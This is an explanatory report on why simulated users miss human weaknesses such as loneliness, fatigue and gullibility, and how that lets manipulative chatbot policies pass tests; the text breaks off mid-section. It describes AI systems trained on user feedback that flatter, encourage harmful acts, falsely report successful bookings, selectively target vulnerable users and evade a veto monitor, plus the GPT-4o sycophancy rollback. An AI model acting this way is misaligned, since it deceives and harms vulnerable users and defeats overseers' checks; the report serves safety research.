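# Human vulnerabilities missing from simulated users, and the manipulation they hide

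## What a simulated user contains and what it leaves out

A user simulator is a program that produces messages, choices or ratings in place of a person. Developers of chatbots, shopping assistants and recommender systems use simulators to train and test their products. A simulated user can ask for a refund, pick a film or rate an answer, but simulators seldom include the effects of a sleepless night or of three months of daily conversation with the same chatbot. Conditions like these can make people easier to manipulate, so a system can do well with simulated users and still harm real ones.

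### Policy, reward and feedback

A trained system has a policy, its rule for choosing what to say or show in each situation. Training changes the policy to raise a number called the reward. For chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next), the reward has mostly come from paid raters. Companies also want to get it from users, through a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or the time a person spends in the product. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give three reasons for this: the data cost the provider nothing, user satisfaction and engagement help its business, and user feedback lets a system adapt to each user.

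The training procedure turns feedback into behaviour over repeated rounds. In each round, the current policy has a batch of conversations, and the especially good ones get a thumbs-up and the especially bad ones a thumbs-down. A learning algorithm then makes responses like the good ones more likely and responses like the bad ones less likely, and the updated policy starts the next round. The feedback can come from people using a released product or from simulated users. The algorithm works the same way with either, so if a simulated user gives a thumbs-up for flattery, the policy learns to flatter.

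Simulated users usually replace people because they are cheaper and faster. Balog and Zhai (2025) point out in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* that simulated tests are cheap and repeatable and take up no real user's time, and that synthetic conversations can fill in where real ones are scarce, expensive or private. Simulated tests can also run in parallel. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim this advantage in *PersonaEval* for their framework, which connects simulated users from existing persona collections to any application a developer wants to test.

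*RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) also gives a more fundamental reason to simulate the users of recommender systems. A log of past behaviour records only how users reacted to what the old system showed them. It contains no reactions to the different things a new policy will show them, but a simulator can at least supply a guess. Logs are even less informative about how users will behave after months of the new policy, because each recommendation changes the user and so affects how they react to the next one.

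Researchers cannot ethically expose a suicidal teenager to a manipulative chatbot to see what happens, but they can run that test on a simulated teenager a thousand times. However, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that simulation can itself do harm by misrepresenting marginalised groups, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) asks whether results with simulated users predict results with people. Designers of simulators are also likely to have the least evidence about the people on whom researchers are least free to experiment.

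A simulator can produce the user's turns and judge the system (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*), but many set-ups use it for only one of these jobs. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop but doesn't grade the assistant. A rule computes the reward as the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1: whether the company's database ended up in the right state, and whether the assistant told the customer everything necessary. In the therapy-like conversations of Williams and colleagues, the simulated user gives feedback on the chatbot's answer but doesn't reply to it. This division matters because a customer whose messages sound lonely cannot raise the reward for exploiting loneliness if a database check decides the reward.

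### Four families of simulator

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, put the task of a conversational simulator into one expression:

P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ)

Here uₜ is what the user says at turn t, Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to that point, and Ψ is whatever the designer has specified about the user, such as age, interests or personal history. The simulator draws the next message from this probability distribution. A fact about the person that appears in neither Cₜ₋₁ nor Ψ can affect the message only if the simulator already has some general tendency that produces the same effect.

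Surveys classify simulators differently. Balog and Zhai distinguish models with explicit rules or interpretable parameters, models fitted to data, and generative models, while *MUSE* (2026) divides older simulators into rule-based and data-driven and newer ones into prompted and trained. To examine human weaknesses, it helps to group simulators into four families by their inputs and outputs.

**Scripted users** are the oldest of the four kinds still in wide use. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues built one to train a dialogue system for which they had no training data, described in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. The user has a goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant and its phone number, and an agenda, which is a stack of things still to say with a goodbye at the bottom. The simulator takes the system's latest move as input and outputs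 the user's next one. If the system asks which part of town the user prefers, the simulator puts an answer on top of the stack, and the user says it next. *MUSE* classifies this design as rule-based, although its inventors called it probabilistic. *ARGUS* (2026) uses a newer form, in which a language model first updates an agenda and a pool of conditions that the assistant's behaviour can trigger, and a second module turns the result into ordinary sentences. A scripted user has a goal and things left to say, but it has a temper only if somebody writes one into the rules.

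**Choice models** come from research on recommender systems, where the user mostly clicks. A model takes a set of items and outputs the one the user chooses, or how long the user watches it. *RecSim NG*, a software platform from Google, lets a designer give each simulated user interests and a level of satisfaction, and a formula that turns these into the probability of each choice. The designer can also set a rule for how the user changes after each exposure. Some of the user's state, including frustration, can be hidden from the recommender. The platform could therefore represent a habit that grows with use. But *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) reports that most work on the behaviour of recommender users has gone into predicting clicks.

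**Language models given a persona prompt** are now the most common kind of simulated user, according to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026). A persona prompt is a written description of a person for the model to play. The model receives this description and the conversation so far, and outputs either the next message or a signal that the conversation is over. One customer in τ-bench, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. Her prompt includes the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." The model may write a sad message or two in response, but nothing in the design makes Mei's sadness deepen, lift or affect how she judges what she is told.

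**Models trained on real users' messages** learn to write the user's side of a conversation instead of the chatbot's. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Given a broad statement of what the user wants and the conversation so far, it produces the user's next message or a marker that ends the conversation. The data contain only what people typed. The researchers identified conversations that probably came from the same user and kept them together when they split the data for training and testing. But each training example comes from a single conversation, so the model has no direct way to learn how a person's tenth visit differs from the first.

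In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that imitating a user is a different problem from asking a helpful assistant to act as one. His simulators use language models that have not yet been trained as assistants, and he describes the user with a long first-person life story instead of a list of traits.

These families differ in how a designer would add a weakness. According to Balog and Zhai, the older, explicit models are rigid but have parameters that a researcher can vary one at a time. Language models handle open conversation far better but are hard to hold to human mental limits. Impatience can be a number in a choice model, but in a persona prompt it is a word whose effect on behaviour still has to be measured.

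### Vulnerability and manipulation

A vulnerability is a lasting trait, such as gullibility, or a passing state, such as exhaustion, that makes a person respond more strongly to manipulation. A designer can write a trait into a profile once, but a state has to come and go, sometimes within the same evening. Traits and states also differ in the cues they leave, where a cue is anything in a conversation from which a policy can infer a vulnerability. A trait may leave cues in every conversation a person has, while exhaustion may show only in the time of day or in a run of misspelt words.

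The word "more" in the definition refers to how much an influence changes a person's behaviour. Suppose flattery raises the chance that a contented person stays in a conversation from 40 to 45 per cent, and the chance that a lonely person stays from 60 to 80 per cent. The lonely person is more likely to stay even without flattery, but the vulnerability is the larger increase, 20 points rather than 5. Psychologists call this 15-point gap a moderation effect, which is the difference that a trait or state makes to how strongly people respond to the same influence. A simulator that made lonely users talk longer, but had flattery add 5 points for everyone, would include loneliness and leave out the vulnerability.

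Giving a simulated user a demographic label does not make it vulnerable. Being 80 years old is not in itself a vulnerability, and many 80-year-olds are harder to fool than much younger people. Labels also affect a language model's behaviour less than one might expect. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) warns that assigning varied personas does not guarantee varied behaviour.

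Williams and colleagues use a related term, the gameable user, for someone whom an assistant can get to give positive feedback by harmful means. Gameable users can be ordinary people, since anyone who cannot see that a booking has failed may thank the assistant that claims it succeeded. Other weaknesses, such as a readiness to rely on a chatbot therapist for every decision, affect some people more than others. A simulator built around an average user is most likely to miss these.

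There is no agreed theory of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that writers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, but may disagree about particular cases. Inducing guilt is a standard example, but perhaps it isn't manipulative when the person is considering a seriously immoral act. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power that gets people to do what they were not at first inclined to do, and says that distinguishing it from persuasion is important and difficult. This report uses "manipulation" to mean influence that works by exploiting a weakness or hiding its purpose, rather than by giving good reasons. A chatbot that tells a user at two in the morning that she will think more clearly after some sleep gives her a reason to stop. One that responds to her goodbye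 by hinting that it will be lonely without her exploits her sense of guilt. Both may change what she does, so counting minutes or clicks is not enough to distinguish them.

### The usual omissions

*The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues that a perfect copy of human behaviour would probably be as hard to build as general human-level intelligence, but that simulators far short of that are still useful. For example, a simulated customer doesn't need a personal history to test whether an assistant can process a refund. The omissions in the table matter when the same kind of simulator is used to show that a system does not manipulate people.

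| Omission | What a person has | What the usual simulator has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state | Moods that build up and change how advice is received | A mood word in the prompt, if anything |
| Attachment | A need for company, and bonds that make it hard to leave | A task, and an ending once the task is done |
| Memory of past contact | Trust or wariness that has grown over weeks | A single conversation that starts from nothing |
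| Body clock | Tiredness, late hours, weaker self-control | No hour of the day, and no fatigue by the last turn |
| Habits | Urges that grow with repetition and defeat the person's own plans | Fixed tastes or a fixed goal |
| Other people | Friends and crowds whose choices serve as evidence | Nobody besides the system |
| Group identity | Loyalties that make some facts unwelcome | A party or religion named in a profile |
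| Childhood | Limited knowledge and immature judgement | A young age assigned to a model with adult knowledge |
| Old age | For some people, failing memory and greater exposure to fraud | An old age assigned to a model with perfect recall |

Several rows in the table follow from reasonable decisions about method. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and pasted its messages by hand into ChatGPT's ordinary chat window. They used temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next, which made the comparison between models cleaner but also removed the effect of past contact. The simulator prompt in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) likewise describes a conversation "in one sitting". It also states that the user is a real person with "a body, emotions, and lived experience",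 but the body is only described in text, with no mechanism to simulate it.

The usual simulated user lacks human memory. It forgets everything between conversations, but within one it can access every word, which no person can. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) concludes that this makes language models unlikely to be useful user simulators without modification, and tries forcing the model to compress what it has read into four slots, roughly the number of items people can hold in mind. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) simulates children in a similar way, by capping the number of statements the model may retain from a text before it answers questions about it.

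Other rows have exceptions too. The user prompt in *MemAudit* (2026) comes with a bank of memories and a record of emotional tendencies, though both were written for invented people and don't come from earlier conversations. Kang uses his life stories to model how members of a political group see their own side and the other. Each of these projects restores one or two rows of the table, but simulating a user who is lonely, tired and in the third month of a daily habit requires several at once.

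## How an omission makes a manipulative policy look harmless

Suppose users ask a chatbot whether to do something rash, such as quitting a job in anger. It can give an honest reply that includes the risks, or a validating reply that tells the user to do it. Each user rates the reply from 0 to 1, and the average rating is the reward. Everyone rates the honest reply 0.7. The validating reply is harmful, and most users rate it 0.2, but the 2 per cent who are gameable rate it 0.9.

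The following comparison of three policies uses invented numbers. A policy that validates everyone gets an average rating of 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.214. One that is always honest gets 0.700. One that validates only the gameable users and is honest with the rest gets 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.704, so training on these ratings slightly favours it. The last column of the table gives each policy's average rating in a simulator with no gameable users.

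| Policy | Average reward from real users | Average reward from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Validates everyone | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| Validates only gameable users | 0.704 | 0.700 |

The simulator includes no users whom the targeting policy would validate, so that policy gives the same replies as the honest policy and earns the same reward. A judge who read every transcript would find nothing wrong. Developers may trust the simulator too much because it does expose the cruder policy that validates everyone.

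### When an omission is dangerous

An omission can hide manipulation like this when three conditions hold:

1. Exploiting the weakness raises the reward.
2. The policy can tell whom the exploit works on, or it works on nearly everyone.
3. No simulated user reacts that way.

Flattery may raise a reward that comes from users' ratings, though not one decided by a database check. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used an automated classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. The classifier measured potential rather than actual harm, and some people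 may simply like to defer. But some users soon regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, and a rating given before sending could not reflect that regret.

The second condition is hard to meet when gameable users are rare. If the policy in the example cannot tell users apart, validation is the better choice only when 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) is greater than 0.7, where p is the gameable share of users. That requires p to be above 71 per cent. The same threshold applies among users who show a particular cue. If 2 per cent of all users are gameable, a cue has to be about 123 times as common among them as among other users before validating the people who show it is the better choice. If half of all users are gameable, 2.5 times is enough. Weak cues can add up over a conversation. Three independent cues, each five times as common among gameable users, would together be enough even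 in the 2 per cent case.

Some exploits, such as a false claim that a booking succeeded, work on almost every customer and need no cue.

An omission can also make a simulator overstate harm. Real people have friends who tell them not to quit, and many distrust a chatbot that agrees with everything. If the simulated users lack these protections and more than 71 per cent of them are gameable, training will produce a policy that validates everyone, although real users would rate it at 0.214. Finding out which way a simulator errs requires a statistical comparison with real people, which a later section covers.

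### Three routes to a false result

A policy trained in simulation may never learn the exploit. In the example, every simulated user rates validation at 0.2, so training makes it rarer and the developer gets an honest policy. If the developer then continues training on ratings from real users, the policy encounters gameable people for the first time and can learn the exploit from their ratings. The clean result from the simulator was correct, but the developer could not use it to predict what the next stage of training would do. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a growing body of work suggesting that optimising language models with simulated users is promising, so developers may well train in this order.

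A company may instead train on real users and test on simulated ones. The policy then learns to target gameable people, but no simulated user triggers the behaviour during testing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn more generally that hand-written and synthetic test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. For this kind of test, it may be enough for a simulated user to write like a gameable person, even if it doesn't react like one, because the policy will then give the harmful reply and a judge can read it. In training, the reaction matters too, because the policy will learn that validation earns little reward if a user who sounds gameable still rates it at 0.2.

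Developers can also use simulated users to tune a safeguard, such as a classifier that detects distressed users so that the chatbot can respond more carefully. If the simulated users state their distress in full sentences, the developer may tune the classifier to recognise such statements. It will then score well on similar simulated users but miss a person whose only sign of distress is that her messages get shorter after midnight. This is an inference from how tuning works, not a documented failure.

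### How many users a test needs

Testing more simulated users helps only if the collection of personas they are drawn from includes gameable people. If a share p of the population is gameable, a random sample of n people includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of including one, a tester needs 149 users when the share is 2 per cent and 2,995 when it is 0.1 per cent.

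Sharma and colleagues found evidence of severe vulnerability, such as several simultaneous crises or suicidal thoughts, in about one in 300 of the interactions they analysed. At that rate, a tester would need 898 randomly chosen interactions for a 95 per cent chance of including one. A particular exploit may not work on everyone in crisis, and may work on people who aren't, so the share relevant to it could be higher or lower. The person also has to raise a subject on which the exploit works, and somebody has to notice one bad reply among hundreds of good ones.

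### The experiment by Williams and colleagues

In 2024 Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback would find such exploits when the simulated users did have the weaknesses that allow them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test situations, and trained it separately in four environments.

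| Environment | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs, gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, after which more users went ahead |
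| Political-questions | A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 3,200 opening situations for each topic within an environment. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in action-advice, where GPT-4o-mini replaced it because its ratings were too unrealistic. The researchers converted the ratings into thumbs by ranking the conversations, because the models were very bad at following instructions to give a thumb only occasionally. In a round of 160 conversations, the top ten counted as thumbs-up and the bottom ten as thumbs-down. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), an algorithm that can learn from unpaired good and bad examples, then updated the policy for the next round. Training continued until the reward stopped rising.

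Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory. Results were similar across three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

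In these runs, every user was gameable. That assumption is reasonable for a hidden booking error, but not for therapy, where many people value being told a difficult truth. So in therapy-talk the researchers mixed gameable users with others who gave better feedback. The chatbot's notes on each user included a trait that implied gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot if the user was gameable, and independence if not. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

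The notes gave the policy an unusually clear cue. In follow-up runs in which half the users were gameable, the researchers made the difference between the groups arbitrary or harder to see. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a model more careful. In another version, the opening messages gave only subtle hints, and the policy struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but did so easily in two. When the openings were identical for both groups, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

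These follow-ups show that a cue need not look like a weakness, but not that a policy can pick out 2 per cent of users from faint hints. With the rewards in the invented example, a policy that manipulated 75 per cent of gameable users and 20 per cent of the others would gain if half of all users were gameable and lose heavily if only 2 per cent were. Williams and colleagues likewise expected error rates to depend on the share of vulnerable users.

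They then ran public benchmarks on the trained models. One tested whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. Another tested whether it praises a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution more when the user claims to have written it, and a third measured how often it completes sentences in toxic language. Scores often stayed the same even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy-talk model trained with 2 per cent gameable users showed no differences from the original model. None of the benchmark prompts involved a trusting patient facing a temptation, so nothing in them would lead the policy to behave differently.

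Efforts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding conversations from safety datasets reduced harm only a little, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Developers who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking. Using GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before the policy could learn from them often helped, but in booking-assistance the policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage customers from booking instead. The veto model had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still missed this subtler behaviour, which the simulated customers continued to reward.

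Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though some of it showed a willingness to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. Such traces may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so they are weak evidence of why it gave the advice.

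The main limitation is that every user was simulated. Williams and colleagues considered an experiment with real people too costly and possibly unethical. They also acknowledged that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action in action-advice always had a good experience and so gave higher ratings. Real experiences can be bad, as when a first cigarette makes someone sick, and omitting them made the simulator overstate harm. The researchers argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like the simulated users did. That is a fair argument that the danger exists, but the experiment cannot show how large this minority is or how clearly its members reveal themselves.

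### Work since 2024

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated the approach with 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted the therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions environments so that half the users in each were gameable, and measured how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than others. This gap was smaller for larger models in therapy-talk (rank correlation −0.84) but larger for larger models in the other two environments (0.81 and 0.72).

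To find out why, the researchers changed action-advice step by step to resemble therapy-talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to break the link between size and harm. The results came close to those of therapy-talk only after the researchers also added the user's vulnerability to the chatbot's notes and removed differences in writing style between the groups. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better when told explicitly that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at detecting and exploiting an unstated wish for approval. A test that states the user's vulnerability could therefore make a large model look safer than it would be with someone who only hints at it.

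Before training, the models' replies did not reliably show which models would become harmful, and most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers checked had no predictive value. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark, which predicted harm well in action-advice but not in therapy-talk. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that is safe before training on user feedback will stay safe afterwards.

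Like the older study, the newer one is limited because a language model produced all the user ratings. That model agreed poorly with a second language model that scored the same replies. The newer study also used a different training algorithm, which compared several replies to the same message. It could therefore reinforce only what a model already had some tendency to write, and safety training had made harmful replies rare. Two models without that safety training became about as harmful in therapy-talk as the smallest chat models, even though they were larger.

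Other researchers have studied real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on public policy, finance and health, in which participants' decisions had real stakes. The later section on identity-protective reasoning covers experiments on how people respond to flattery.

Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, two of the researchers from the 2024 experiment, have since worked at OpenAI on a way to test models without inventing the users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, starts with real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying information. The researchers cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply, so any cues in the user's messages come from a real person.

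The test of the method covered about 1.3 million conversations. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13. The replayed conversations were also harder to recognise as tests. A language model classified about 5 per cent of them as evaluations, roughly the same as for real traffic, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from traditional evaluations.

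The method can miss manipulation. Because the real user never answers the new reply, the test cannot show how that person would change over the following hour or month. Rare failures are also easy to miss. One that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of turning up in a sample of a million. The method's accuracy also varied, and it underestimated one type of misbehaviour by a factor of 21, apparently because the test set-up differed from the live product.

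### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

By then, OpenAI had itself trained a model on user feedback. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

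The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

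The post-mortem describes four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results were generally good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Staff talked with the model and judged how it felt to use | Some thought its behaviour slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for |
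| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | They did not test for flattery of ordinary users |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns from a small group of users | The users seemed to like the new model |

OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The company had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease, and it chose the numbers.

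The A/B tests used real users, who presumably had the usual human weaknesses, and the post-mortem does not list simulated users as a cause. The tests missed the problem because they measured approval, which was also part of the training reward. The targeting policy in the invented example would also pass such a test, because real users rate it at 0.704 and the honest policy at 0.700. Replacing simulated users with people solves only part of the problem if the test still measures only their ratings.

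The GPT-4o update changed ChatGPT's behaviour so widely that OpenAI could see something was wrong within two days of the full release. A policy that flattered only 2 per cent of users would probably have drawn far fewer complaints, even though 2 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users was 10 million people. That figure is based on the 500 million weekly users reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update.

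After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and comment on them. A sycophancy test might well have caught the April update, which flattered users in general. But the sycophancy tests that Williams and colleagues used missed a model that gave its worst advice only to a few trusting patients.

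## Emotional state: simulated users are too calm and cooperative

A customer whose refund has failed twice may accept a small voucher just to end the conversation. Someone ashamed of a gambling debt may follow bad advice from the first listener who doesn't judge him. Someone in distress may give the highest rating to whatever brings relief, including false reassurance. Emotions can also protect people, as when anger makes a customer refuse an unfair offer. A simulated user has these emotional vulnerabilities only if its mood changes what it accepts and how it rates the system. Otherwise, a policy gets no extra reward for exploiting that mood.

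Researchers who compare simulated users with people have found strong evidence that simulated users are too cooperative, but more mixed evidence that they are too calm. These researchers have mostly studied ordinary tasks, and have not measured how an angry person's decisions differ from a calm person's.

### Customers played by people and by models

Zhou and colleagues ran τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, with people in place of the simulator. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The participants played the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. The researchers then gave the same tasks to 31 language-model simulators. GPT-5.2 was the assistant throughout, so only the customers changed.

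The study compared simulators with people on four behavioural measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages, people in 15.3 per cent |
| Information pattern | How much the user reveals, and how early | UserLM-8B gave 4.8 names, codes or numbers per message, people 2.6 |
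| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions and pushback | GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6 per cent of messages, people in 7.3 per cent |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion words, accusations and changes of approach | GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1 per cent of messages, people in 8.4 per cent |

Each measure is an average over several behaviours. If M is a simulator's value for a behaviour and H is the value for people, the score for that behaviour is

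100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

Identical values score 100, and the two politeness rates in the table score about 48. The researchers then combined the four measures, D1 to D4, with two others into a User-Sim Index:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the assistant's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with people, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval is a score out of 100 for how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's.

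On the index, separate groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. About two-fifths of that gap came from communication style and nearly a quarter from ratings. Reaction to errors contributed only 6 per cent, so missing anger does not explain most of the difference between simulated customers and people.

In one airline example, the assistant could not find the customer's trip from New York to Chicago. The human participant bluntly rejected what it offered and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help and told the assistant to add three bags to a booking between Seattle and Dallas. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

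The assistant succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers who volunteer everything at the start, go along with the assistant's errors and never become truly frustrated. The study did not separate these causes, and volunteering everything at the start could by itself account for much of the difference. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour gave the assistant lower success rates than people did, apparently because those models were bad at following the task instructions.

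Simulators also tended to rate the assistant more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than the participants did by 55 per cent of the scale, and its overall performance by 18 per cent, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would be training the assistant on the opinions of simulated customers who are less easily annoyed than real ones.

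The direct evidence on emotion is weaker. The researchers searched all of a user's messages for words such as "frustrated" and "ugh", without checking whether the assistant had just made a mistake. On a subset of 50 tasks, people used such words in 1.3 per cent of messages, and so did GPT-5-mini with the standard prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors, its rate of emotion words fell to 0.7 per cent, its score for reaction to errors fell from 73.6 to 50.1, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one small experiment with one prompt, but it suggests that telling a model to show frustration does not reliably produce it.

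### Other groups and other conversations

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues took 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, chosen so that an assistant succeeded in exactly half of its attempts with simulated customers. With participants in the United States, it succeeded in 45.2 per cent. These averages are close only because two larger errors largely cancelled out. On the tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time, and on those where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0 per cent of the time.

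The simulator's errors also varied between groups of people. The assistant completed 50.6 per cent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator's calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap in success grew to almost 19 points, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The study also included young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Success rates did not differ significantly across the countries, but the simulator's error was larger for Indian participants (18.9 points) than for young speakers of Standard American English (13.0). Seshadri and colleagues did not test whether emotion explains any of these differences, but their results mean that a simulator that matches one group's patience or politeness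 may not match another's.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* avoids role-play by starting with 1,000 real conversations in which people brought their own tasks to a chatbot. The researchers summarised each task and gave the summary to seven simulators. The simulated users gave much more positive feedback than the real users and disclosed more about themselves. The prompted simulators also wrote far more. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102.

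These simulated users expressed more emotion than real users did, but it was often joy. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona came closest to real users' overall mix of emotions. UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on real messages, was the most realistic simulator in most other respects, but it did not reproduce how emotion varies with the subject, such as the greater sadness of people who want help with a song or poem.

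In a medical setting, simulated users can instead show too much negative emotion. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared patients played by language models with patients played by people. The human players' responses were neutral 69.3 per cent of the time. The models' responses were neutral 18.3 percentage points less often and showed more fear, disgust and sadness. A model can evidently produce plenty of negative emotion when its role calls for it, but that does not mean the emotion affects its decisions.

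Simulated users may also fail to show the irritation people feel when contradicted. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared users' actual next messages in ChatGPT conversations with simulated ones. Real users pushed back more when the assistant challenged an opinion they had stated as their own. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less and tended to repeat its request, although another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users. The main simulator's objections depended more on whether the assistant was factually wrong, and it even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. A prompt that limited its knowledge made it defend its opinion more like real users do. Its apparent calm may therefore come partly from having access to the right answer.

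### Clients who recover too quickly

Distress matters most in conversations about mental health. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), GPT-4o played a distressed client with problems such as academic stress and isolation. Twelve trained peer supporters in Singapore, who offer emotional support but are not professional therapists, each chatted with the simulated client for an average of about half an hour. Six mental health professionals then reviewed the recordings.

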